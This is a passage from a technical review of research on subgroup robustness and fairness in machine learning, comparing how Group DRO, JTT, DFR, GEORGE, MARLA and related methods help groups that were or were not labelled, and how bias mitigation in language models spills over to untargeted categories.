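Randomly splitting the useful groups into eight made little difference in the experiments, and the lowest divergence after the split was 0.113. Entirely random groups did not help, and the lowest divergence with them was 0.527.

Using finer groups to tune JTT was riskier, based on AUC scores from three of the datasets. On CelebA, the choice of groups hardly mattered.

| Groups used for tuning | MNIST | CheXpert | CivilComments |
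|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, for comparison | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.805 |
| None | 0.925 | 0.734 | 0.786 |
| S and label | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.786 |
| A and label | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| A, S and label | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.831 |

The finest grouping, ideal by the divergence measure, led to the worst choice on the X-rays. Dividing a small validation set into eight groups leaves few images in each, so chance has more influence on the lowest group score. Also on the X-rays, tuning by S and label did as well as tuning by A and label, so the visible groups are not always a bad choice.

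Much finer groupings can harm performance. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran Group DRO on scientific images, using groups taken from existing records. On microscope images of proteins, they compared 35 groups based on cell type with 1,457 groups based on the plate that held the sample. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed and false detections.

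| Groups | Best F1 | F1 with the largest step size |
|---|---|---|
| 35 cell types | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| 1,457 plates | 50.8% | 42.3% |

The step size sets how quickly Group DRO changes the weights of the groups. On wildlife photographs grouped by 243 camera locations, many with very few images, raising it from 0.01 to 1 reduced F1 from 26.1% to 9.3%. These results are compatible with the random split being harmless, because eight groups of reasonable size pose a different problem from 1,457 mostly small ones. The cell type and plate groupings also differ in the information they carry, as well as in how finely they divide the data.

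### Noisy labels and proxies

Group labels are often wrong, and the damage depends on the kind of error. One noisy grouping in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* redraws half of the (A, label) group assignments in the proportions of the training data. If the draw ignores an example's true group, balancing still raises each rare group from 6.25% to about 16% of the data, compared with 25% for perfect labels. Flipping only 10% of the labels for A would be slightly worse, with each rare group at about 14% after balancing.

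Flipped labels do so much harm because most of them come from common groups. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the true share of a rare group after balancing with flipped labels. The shares below are for two rare groups that each start with 2% of the data.

| Labels flipped | True share of each rare group after balancing |
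|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2% |

When 5% of the labels are flipped, more than half of the examples labelled as rare come from a common group. Stromberg and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of a network's last layer, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as noise increases and matches that of standard training at 50% noise.

Their experiments on real data mostly agree. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, 5% to 10% noise in the group labels removed most of their benefit. Performance also dropped sharply on CelebA. On Waterbirds, noise had almost no effect, because they refitted the last layer on data that were already balanced. They also tested a method that ignores group labels and gives more weight to examples that a deliberately simple model gets wrong. On CelebA and MultiNLI, it outperformed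 the label-based methods once 10% of the group labels were wrong.

The same arithmetic applies when a named attribute is a proxy for an unanticipated shortcut, as lipstick is for sex in the CelebA experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, because the proxy acts as a noisy label for the shortcut. If its mismatches were random, a proxy that agreed with the shortcut 95% of the time would give groups as rare as those in the table less than half of their intended share. Transfer through a proxy is therefore possible, but it weakens quickly when the groups that need help are rare.

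### Groups that mix opposite cases

A grouping can obscure a shortcut even without mislabelling. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, call a grouping *clean* if each group contains one combination of shortcut and label. They call it *imperfect* if groups mix several combinations and reweighting the groups cannot recover a distribution free of the shortcut.

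They illustrate the effect of changing group weights with two groups of equal size. Half of the examples in each group have some attribute. In group 1, the label is positive for all examples with the attribute and half of those without it. In group 2, it is positive for half of those with the attribute and none of those without it.

| Weight on group 1 | Positive labels with the attribute | Positive labels without it |
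|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The difference is 50 percentage points at any weight, so Group DRO cannot make the attribute uninformative.

Zhou and colleagues created a similar conflict in CelebA by dividing the training images into two groups. The second group contained all 1,387 blond men and 48,749 dark-haired women, but no blond women. Giving that group more weight increases the influence of blond men, but it also strengthens the association between women and dark hair. They made another mixed grouping for MultiNLI. They also grouped a set of tweets by the writer's predicted dialect, ignoring whether each tweet was labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The scores below are worst-group accuracies over the clean groups.

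| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | Resampling, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 44.2% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 26.1% |

The imperfect groups removed nearly all of Group DRO's advantage, and resampling by dialect left the worst group eight points lower than standard training did. The tweet experiment is the most realistic case, since many developers would group by a sensitive attribute alone. Its result also matches the divergence calculation, in which balancing A without the label does not help.

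When Zhou and colleagues automatically sorted the tweets into eight clusters by meaning, Group DRO scored 32.8%, slightly below standard training. Clustering did help on the tabular benchmarks of Kim, Jo and Chae, so the benefit depends on whether the clusters happen to separate the examples where a shortcut fails.

Zhou and colleagues' method, GC-DRO, also changes the weights of individual examples within each group, favouring those with high loss. Unlike Group DRO, it can therefore give more weight to a neglected subgroup inside a named group. With imperfect groups, it scored 82.9% on CelebA, 75.3% on MultiNLI and 48.4% on the tweets. However, its average accuracy on CelebA was 89.3%, compared with 95.9% for standard training. Zhou and colleagues also selected every model by its worst accuracy on clean validation groups, which requires knowing the shortcut.

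### Changing a group's share of the training data

All of these methods assume that a group benefits when it counts for more in training. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then refitted its last layer on equally sized new samples, varying a chosen group's share from 0% to 100%.

Many groups did equally well whether they made up none or all of the refitting data. For example, a chest X-ray model was as accurate on older patients after refitting without any of them as after refitting on them alone. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the refitting data contained none of them. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the refitting data. Some groups gained almost nothing even though they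 were rare in the original data or the first model did poorly on them.

The better predictor was how differently the network represents the groups. Alloula and colleagues measured this by *total variation distance*, which is 0 if two groups with the same label have identical distributions of internal features and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each label, they prove that replacing one last layer with another changes accuracy on the group by at most

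2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

The bound applies to any two last layers on the same features, so it also limits how much DFR can change accuracy on an unanticipated group, provided that the group has the same mix of labels as the test set. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by one point, the group's accuracy can rise or fall by at most 11 points. DFR therefore cannot greatly help or seriously harm a group that the network barely distinguishes from the rest.

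In practice the bound is loose. In an experiment with red and green digits, the distance between the colours was about 0.08, so the bound allowed a change of 16 points even with no change overall, but accuracy on each colour hardly depended on its share. Measuring the distance also requires group labels, so the bound can't be calculated for a group that nobody has identified.

The first model had usually seen every group, so this is an easier test than leaving a group out of training. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch without a group, accuracy on that group again fell more if its features were more distinct. They also refitted two large radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Balancing the data used for refitting by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by scan type or X-ray angle raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points.

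## Benchmark tests that withhold some groups

Several standard datasets have labels for more than one attribute. Researchers can reveal one attribute to a training method, withhold the others, and then score the method on groups that involve all of them. The withheld groups suffer from imbalances and shortcuts already in the data, rather than from shortcuts planted for the test. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* includes nine such tests alongside its theorem about omitted groups.

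### One attribute revealed

The tests use four datasets. The two that are new here are MIMIC-IV, which contains hospital records, and GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks.

| Dataset | Attribute revealed | Groups scored |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | One identity (Black, LGBTQ or Muslim) | 16: eight identities, each toxic or non-toxic |
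| CheXpert | Race or gender | 12: race, gender and label combined |
| MIMIC-IV | Race or gender | 10: race and gender combined |
| GRACE | Age or sex | 4: age and sex combined |

Methods that need group labels in training, such as Group DRO, received labels only for the revealed attribute. When "Black" was revealed on CivilComments, for example, they had four named groups, formed by splitting comments by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Black people. Tuning also used only the named groups. The table shows the lowest accuracy among all scored groups, averaged over three runs.

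| Method | CivilComments, Black revealed | CivilComments, LGBTQ revealed | CivilComments, Muslim revealed | CheXpert, race revealed | CheXpert, gender revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| JTT | 57.8% | 57.7% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| DFR | 66.5% | 64.0% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 63.4% |
| Group DRO | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
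| Class-rebalanced last layer | 62.8% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Group DRO raised the score by 15 to 19 points on CivilComments and by about 28 points on CheXpert. These scores mix named and withheld groups, so they don't directly measure performance on the withheld ones.

Each group scored in the three CivilComments tests is defined by a single identity, so the group that scored 48.0% under standard training can have been a named group in at most one of them. It was withheld in at least two, and Group DRO still raised its accuracy to at least 62.9%. Unless the worst group changed from run to run, transfer improved this group's accuracy by about 15 points or more.

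### How much of the gain comes from class balance

The last row of the table suggests a simple explanation. This method keeps a standard model's features and refits its last layer so that each class counts equally. It uses no identity, race or gender labels in training, and the named groups affect only when training stops. It still produced 79% to 101% of Group DRO's gain on CivilComments and a slightly larger gain than Group DRO on CheXpert. Group DRO ranged from 3.9 points better than this method to 1.5 points worse. On CheXpert, each method's results varied by about seven points between runs, so the difference there means little. Both methods ran with a single fixed setting, so neither had an advantage from tuning.

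The definition of Group DRO's groups helps explain the similarity. When "Black" is the revealed identity, a toxic comment about Muslims belongs to the named group "toxic, does not mention Black people". If Group DRO gives more weight to the toxic groups, it therefore gives more weight to toxic comments about every identity. The model then labels more comments as toxic, including more of the toxic ones in the withheld groups.

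Group DRO lowered average accuracy from 92.3% to about 89.4% on CivilComments and from 88.6% to 80.9% on CheXpert. Yang and colleagues found a related trade-off across many models. On representative datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. A model can gain on its worst group by predicting a rare label more often, but this also produces more false alarms.

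The gains on CivilComments therefore do transfer, but most of the transfer could come from balancing the labels. A developer could have obtained most of the gain without naming any identity.

### Losses on the heart registry

On GRACE, standard training had higher worst-group accuracy than 13 of the 15 alternatives, whether the revealed attribute was age or sex. The results below are for tests that revealed age. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer with more weight on examples that the standard model predicts poorly. The researchers did not report Group DRO results for GRACE.

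| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.1% | 95.1% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 92.6% |
| AFR | 84.0% | 90.9% |
| CVaR training | 47.5% | 72.0% |
| Class-balanced resampling | 35.4% | 64.6% |

These losses are in accuracy, which is a poor measure for this task because only 3.9% of the test patients died in hospital. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be about 96% accurate, slightly better than the model from standard training. Class-balanced resampling makes deaths count as much as survivals, which encourages the model to predict death for many more patients. This lowers accuracy sharply, even if the model identifies more of the patients who are at risk. The groups are defined by age and sex alone, not by outcome, so each group's accuracy also depends mostly on its survivors.

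The same problem may affect MIMIC-IV. About 80.0% of its test patients were not readmitted within 30 days, and standard training's average accuracy was also 80.0%. Several other methods had almost exactly the same average and worst-group scores, as one would expect if they rarely or never predicted readmission. The clinical tests are therefore weak evidence for or against transfer.

### Group knowledge that enters through tuning

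The partial-knowledge tests kept the withheld groups out of tuning, but many benchmark comparisons tune on the same groups they test. *ProME*, for example, learns its features without group labels, but then refits the last layer on group-labelled validation data and chooses between candidate networks by their worst-group accuracy on those data. As with JTT, a gain on those groups is therefore not evidence of transfer.

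Results for JTT on CelebA suggest how much group labels in the validation data can matter. In the original paper, Liu and colleagues used these labels and reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. Yang and colleagues ran JTT without them and obtained 48.3%, compared with 57.6% for standard training under the same conditions. The two JTT results come from different code, so the missing labels may not explain the whole 33-point gap.

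Yang and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison by applying different stopping rules to the same training runs. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping when worst-group accuracy was highest.

| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CheXpert | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Best class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
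| Best overall AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Best overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

A developer who had no group labels and stopped at the best overall accuracy would thus lose 15 points on average. Using class labels would recover most of that loss. This fits the partial-knowledge results, where much of the difficulty also came from a rare label.

### Inferring groups from a network's features

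Some methods are designed to find the neglected groups automatically. If such a method uses no group labels for training or tuning, every group in the benchmark is withheld from it, and its gains count as transfer.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, proposed a method called GEORGE, which works in four steps:

1. Train a standard model on the ordinary class labels.
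2. Take the features from the layer before the final decision and compress them to fewer dimensions.
3. Divide each class into clusters of examples with similar features. An automatic score sets the number of clusters, and a further step splits large clusters to find small ones inside them.
4. Train a new model by Group DRO, with the clusters as its groups, and keep the version that does best on the worst cluster in the validation set.

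The method depends on the neglected group being overrepresented in some clusters. The table compares the group's share of its class with its share of the best-matching cluster. The "Digits" task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9, with 95% of the eights removed.

| Neglected group | Share of its class | Share of the cluster | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
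| Digits: eights | 1.2% | 54% | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA: blond men | 6% | 14% | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| CelebA: blond men, other features | 6% | 93% | 40.3% | 87.3% |

On CelebA, the first set of clusters was poor. Six out of seven images in the relevant cluster were of blond women, so giving it more weight mostly helped a group that the model already classified well. Group DRO reached 89.3% with the true groups, and GEORGE achieved about a quarter of Group DRO's gain. For the last row, Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the images by features from a large pretrained image network. The cluster was then almost entirely blond men, and GEORGE nearly matched Group DRO.

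However, those pretrained features did worse than the original ones on the other datasets, and a developer without group labels cannot be certain which features to use. Accuracy on the worst cluster is an imperfect guide. With the first set of clusters on CelebA, GEORGE's accuracy on the worst cluster was 70.8%, 17 points above its accuracy on the true worst group.

The makeup of the validation data can also supply group knowledge without labels. The original Waterbirds validation set has a much larger share of birds on unusual backgrounds than the training set, and building it required knowing that backgrounds mattered. Sohoni and colleagues normally reweighted it so that rare groups were as rare as in training. When they left it unweighted, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%, close to the 83.8% that true group labels for validation would have given.

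In theory, clustering should find the groups that matter most, because a model that decides from features can have very different accuracy on two groups with the same label only if their features differ. If the groups' feature distributions are identical, no method can separate them by those features, but the model must also be equally accurate on both. Groups whose features differ may still overlap too much for a clustering method to separate them. Sohoni and colleagues also proved that, under strong conditions, GEORGE approaches the best possible worst-group loss as quickly as a method with the true group labels, at a rate of about 1/√n for n examples. One condition is that each hidden group forms its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud in a feature space that the method can recover.

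Identifying a group doesn't guarantee that training can improve performance on it. In a set of skin images, about half of the benign examples contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise. The standard model had an AUC of 0.957 overall, but 0.922 when the benign examples were limited to those without a patch and 0.875 when they were limited to those that had required a biopsy. GEORGE's clusters separated out the biopsy cases in 70% of runs, even though the labels it was given didn't distinguish them. Yet its AUC for these cases was only 0.876, and Group DRO with the true groups scored 0.875. GEORGE did slightly worse than standard training on images without a patch, and its overall AUC was lower, at 0.927.

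Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two causes of poor performance on a group that may explain such results. If the group is rare, giving it more weight may help. If it is inherently hard because its members look like members of another class, reweighting the same examples will not remove the problem.

### Correcting the directions where errors concentrate

MARLA, the method that *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proposes, doesn't divide the examples into groups. It trains a standard model on 80% of the training data and uses the other 20% to correct it. For each example in the second part, let p be the probability that the model gives to the true label. The example's weight is proportional to

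exp( γ · (1 − p) )

where γ sets how strongly the method emphasises mistakes. With γ = 8, an example with p = 0.2 has about 400 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. MARLA next finds the k directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most. It then learns a correction that can use only those directions:

new scores = old scores + Aᵀ Vᵀ z

Here z is the vector of features, V holds the k directions, and A is a small matrix that starts at zero. The restriction keeps the correction from changing the model's decisions in unrelated ways.

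The researchers tested MARLA without group labels and chose its settings by worst-class accuracy. They also tried the same kind of correction along random directions and the directions in which the unweighted examples vary most.

| Dataset | Standard training | MARLA | Directions of greatest unweighted variation | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 76.6% | 64.7% |
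| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 77.0% |

The CivilComments baseline comes from different runs from the partial-knowledge tests, so the scores in the two tables are not comparable.

The choice of directions clearly matters on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but on MIMIC-IV, random directions achieved most of the gain. The weights may explain why the results differ. MARLA raised worst-group accuracy by 21 points on Waterbirds, where the group with the most errors received 12.7 times its proportional share of the weight. The gain was less than one point on GRACE, where the group with the most errors received only 1.2 times its share.

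Tuning on group labels raised MARLA's worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CivilComments and 2.2 on CelebA. MARLA's gains on these datasets are therefore good evidence that a method can help groups without labels for them. MARLA also had the highest score in six of the nine partial-knowledge tests, although on CheXpert it was only about two points ahead of the class-rebalanced last layer.

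MARLA can fail when a low probability on the true label reflects a wrong label or an unpredictable outcome instead of a neglected group. It can also fail when the group's errors are spread over too many directions. In an artificial dataset with several small groups that each depended on a different feature, worst-group accuracy recovered only when k was at least the number of groups. Because MARLA changes only the final scores, it also can't supply a feature that the network never learned.

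The size of the omitted group also matters. In the simulation with opposite cues, where Group DRO harmed the omitted group, MARLA was more accurate on that group than standard training in 10 of 12 settings. It was less accurate, by eight and two points, in two of the settings where that group was smallest. Results in those settings varied widely between runs, but they fit the expectation that the model makes too few errors on a very small group to determine the directions.

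### Groups absent from training

All the groups discussed so far had at least some examples in training. BREEDS, a family of datasets built from ImageNet, instead tests models on groups that were missing from training. It uses a hierarchy of word meanings to combine narrow classes into broad ones, then puts different narrow classes in the training and test sets. For example, the class "bear" might contain brown bears in training and polar bears in the test.

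Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including one BREEDS dataset, Living17. They sorted the datasets by the main difficulty in each, then measured the effect of balancing either the data used to learn the features or the data used to fit the last layer.

| Main difficulty | Balanced data for features | Balanced data for last layer |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
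| A rare label | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| A rare attribute | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| An attribute absent from training | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

Refitting the last layer helped with shortcuts and rare labels, but not with attributes absent from the training data. Results are similarly discouraging on ImageNetBG, which tests familiar objects on altered backgrounds, and NICO++, which has no training examples for some combinations of object and setting.

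| Method | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.8% | 35.0% | 27.7% |
| Group DRO | 76.4% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| DFR | 74.4% | 38.0% | 26.3% |
| JTT | 77.0% | 30.6% | 28.3% |
| Class-rebalanced last layer | 78.2% | 33.3% | 31.1% |

None of the 16 alternatives that Yang and colleagues report for this setting beat standard training on all three datasets. The gains on Living17 are also small. Its test set has about 100 images per class, so a rise from 27.7% to 31.1% means only three or four more images classified correctly.

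These experiments used no attribute labels, and methods such as Group DRO treated each class as a group. They therefore test whether balancing classes helps groups absent from training, but not whether naming one attribute would help with new values of another. Still, class balance explains much of the gain in the partial-knowledge tests, and a developer should not expect that part of the gain to extend to such groups.

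Better features may help such groups more than better weights. When Yang and colleagues pretrained image models on larger and more varied datasets, worst-group accuracy rose consistently. That result covers several kinds of difficulty, so it is only indirect evidence about absent groups.

### Shifts inside a named group

The members of a named group can change between training and test while the group's label stays the same. In the CelebA test by Jo and colleagues, where blond men wore glasses only in the test images, Group DRO lost about 30 points. DFR fell by a similar amount, from 80.7% to 50.3%. PDE, which starts with a balanced subset and gradually adds data, was the most accurate method on the ordinary version but fell from 91.0% to 56.3%.

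Jo and colleagues proposed an extension of Group DRO for this problem. During training, it replaces each example's features with nearby ones that increase the loss, so the model must also handle variants that are absent from the data. For a group with n examples, the features can move by up to

ε / √n

where ε is a number that the developer tunes. Small groups get a larger radius because their few examples are a less reliable guide to the whole group. In the ordinary CelebA training set, the radius for blond men would be about seven times that for dark-haired women. The extension scored 72.1% on the shifted version, 12 points more than Group DRO. Nothing in the method refers to glasses, so this is positive transfer to a withheld variant, with Group DRO as the baseline.

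The earlier experiments did not include a score for standard training on the shifted data. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) repeated the CelebA test and reported that score in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*. They also created a shifted version of CivilComments. Its training set contained toxic comments that mentioned Black people but not white people, while all the toxic test comments that mentioned Black people also mentioned white people.

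| Shifted dataset | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.0% | 59.2% |
| CivilComments | 36.8% | 34.8% |

The two columns come from experiments with different access to group labels, so the differences are approximate, but the one on CelebA is too large to dismiss. Group DRO was probably about 34 points more accurate than standard training on the shifted group, although it was much less accurate there than on ordinary blond men. A plausible reason for the gain is that glasses don't change the main problem, the link between sex and hair colour, so a model that relies less on sex will do better on blond men with or without glasses.

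On CivilComments, the two-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so training on the named group did not detectably improve performance on a variant that mentioned a second identity.

Shen and colleagues' own method uses validation data to learn how strongly to emphasise groups and how far to move the features. Its best versions scored 82.8% on CelebA and 59.5% on CivilComments. A version that didn't move the features still reached 77.0% and 57.9%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. In a third test, with rotated digits, the validation set also contained the rotated images, so the shift was not fully withheld.

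### Why these results look kinder than those with planted shortcuts

In UrbanCars, Group DRO with background labels reduced accuracy by 17 points on cars pictured with an unusual object but a typical background. The results on CivilComments and CheXpert are less clear, for at least two reasons.

One difference is how the named and withheld groups are related. In UrbanCars, the object predicts the label so well that a model can easily use it in place of the background. Race and gender are unlikely to predict an abnormal X-ray nearly as well, so a model that relies less on one would gain little accuracy by relying more on the other. The groups in the benchmark tests also share a problem, a rare label, and correcting it for the named groups corrects it for many of the withheld ones. Blond men with and without glasses likewise share a problem.

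The other cause is the use of worst-group accuracy, which measures only the lowest-scoring group. In UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose while accuracy on another group fell, and the CivilComments and CheXpert results are also worst-group scores. On CheXpert, accuracy on a withheld group could have fallen from 90% to 70% under Group DRO without lowering the reported 69.6%. Average accuracy fell by almost eight points, so the model did worse on some patients' X-rays, but the published scores don't show whether those patients belonged to named or withheld groups.

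## Language models: effects of improving one group or category on the others

Developers often try to reduce a language model's bias in one category, such as gender, and then measure the result only in that category. Researchers call a change in an untargeted category, good or bad, a *spillover*. A spillover resembles a transfer effect, but many studies measure it with a bias score instead of accuracy. Within a category such as religion, bias may fall for some groups and rise for others.

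### Stereotype scores in ten models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) measured spillover in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has an opening sentence, such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" for race, and three possible continuations.

| Type of continuation | Content |
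|---|---|
| Stereotype | The neighbor can't speak English |
| Anti-stereotype | The neighbor is a college-educated teacher |
| Unrelated | A remark about dogs' tails |

The benchmark has three scores, all based on the probabilities that the model gives to these continuations:

- The *coherence score* L is the percentage of items where the model prefers the stereotype or the anti-stereotype to the unrelated sentence.
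- The *stereotype score* S is the percentage of items where it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- The *combined score* is L · min(S, 100 − S) / 50. It is 100 for a fully coherent model with no preference.

Chand and colleagues tested four techniques. Logit steering and activation patching use pairs such as "He is" and "She is" to estimate a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the bias, and then subtract it. Logit steering does this in one layer and activation patching in the last five. Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. BiasEdit changes some of the model's parameters to make the stereotype and the anti-stereotype equally likely.

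The researchers applied each technique to each category in each model, for a total of 160 interventions. They scored every intervention on all four categories, which gave 160 on-target and 480 off-target evaluations. The combined score improved significantly in 20.6% of the on-target evaluations and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the off-target ones.

These figures are weaker evidence of spillover than they appear, mainly because the combined score also falls when the model becomes less coherent. In the invented example below, the last model has a weaker preference for stereotypes than the original, but its combined score is lower.

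| Model | Coherence | Stereotype | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 60 | 76 |
| Less coherent, same preference | 85 | 60 | 68 |
| Less coherent, weaker preference | 80 | 55 | 72 |

Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models. The combined score for profession dropped by an average of 3.2 points whether the techniques targeted profession or race, which suggests that they damaged the models generally rather than trading one bias for another. But loss of coherence doesn't explain everything, because Chand and colleagues also plotted the stereotype scores separately, and many interventions that reduced stereotyping in the targeted category increased it in other categories.

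Many interventions also failed to lower the stereotype score in the category they targeted. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of runs, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. Spillover from a failed intervention is weak evidence about the side effects of a successful one. BiasEdit's success rate may be too high, because the researchers trained it on StereoSet items.

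The race category has 976 items, but religion has only 78, so a single changed preference moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points and the combined score by up to 2.6. Religion had both the largest beneficial spillovers and the largest harmful ones, as one would expect from a small sample. Chand and colleagues mention this explanation, but also suggest that models represent religion in a way that overlaps with race and gender.

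StereoSet's creators had named the untargeted categories and written items about them, so these categories were not fully unanticipated. The 31.5% rate applies to well-known categories, and the rate for groups that no benchmark covers could be higher or lower.

### Gender training in three models

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, measured accuracy, so their results are easier to compare with a transfer effect. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about gender from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias. They then tested the models on gender and nine other categories, including transgender identity, which they had separated from the gender questions.

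Each BBQ question appears in both an ambiguous and a clear context. In one example, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a bad preschool teacher. With no further information, the correct answer is "Not answerable". The clear version adds that the female teacher had many negative reviews, so she is the correct answer.

The training method was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. For each pair, it minimises

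−log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers turned 3,847 gender questions into 7,694 pairs and kept 961 others for testing.

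Overall accuracy rose in all nine untargeted categories in all three models. The average gain was 13.0 points for Mistral, 5.9 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen. The results are more mixed when the two contexts are considered separately. The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy for gender and five of the other categories.

| Category | Mistral, ambiguous | Mistral, clear | Llama, ambiguous | Llama, clear | Qwen, ambiguous | Qwen, clear |
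|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (targeted) | +10.8 | +29.6 | +19.8 | +10.6 | +0.6 | +8.1 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +25.5 | +11.6 | +3.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Age | +1.9 | +23.6 | +6.4 | +9.7 | +8.4 | +3.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 | +26.7 | −4.0 | +9.1 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | +33.2 | −5.6 | +12.6 | −0.2 | +7.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | +25.1 | −14.3 | +20.3 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

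For Qwen on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation, the paper reports a drop of 2.1 points, but its other tables imply the 0.2 shown here.

In clear contexts, accuracy rose in every category. In ambiguous contexts, the 27 combinations of model and untargeted category included 14 significant gains and five significant losses. Three of the losses were in physical appearance, and the other two were Llama's, in disability and sexual orientation.

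Every wrong answer to an ambiguous question names a person, so the models had become more likely to name someone on questions about physical appearance. This would help in clear contexts, where the correct answer is a person. Accuracy does not measure whether the wrong answers followed a stereotype, so the losses are real errors but may not reflect stronger prejudice.

The gains may also arise because all BBQ questions follow the same rule, which is to name a person only when the text provides evidence. A model can learn this rule from gender questions and apply it to every other category. With planted shortcuts, by contrast, correcting one shortcut did not discourage the model from using another. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning about bias from learning the benchmark's format. A comparison model trained on BBQ-style questions with no social content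 would have helped separate the two.

Both studies found that spillover is uneven and that a score for the targeted category can hide losses elsewhere. Only Paraschou and colleagues found mostly gains. The studies used different training methods, benchmarks and scores, so their results don't establish whether gains or losses are more common.

### Identities left out of toxicity training

On CivilComments, Group DRO with labels for one identity raised accuracy on a withheld group by about 15 points, probably because it balanced toxic and non-toxic comments. Other experiments test whether what a classifier learns about one identity applies to another.

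In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) combined four datasets to collect hate speech against ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, and Asian people. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on hate speech against one group and tested it on the others. F1 often fell from over 70 to below 40. Classifiers generalized better between race and religion than from either to gender and sexuality. These results suggest that much of what a classifier learns about hate speech is specific to the targeted group, which would limit how far a correction for one identity can help another. However, they did not apply a robustness method, so the study did not measure whether robustness gains transfer.

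Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used 35 of 50 identity terms to train such a correction and tested it on the rest. Their standard toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They measured this disparity by replacing one identity term with another and averaging the change in predicted toxicity.

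Their main method, *counterfactual logit pairing*, swaps the identity terms in each training comment and penalises any difference between the model's scores for the two versions. The table shows the average change in predicted toxicity on short, non-toxic comments, over ten runs.

| Method | Training terms | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Replacing all 35 terms with one placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
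| Adding comments with swapped terms | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, moderate penalty | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 |

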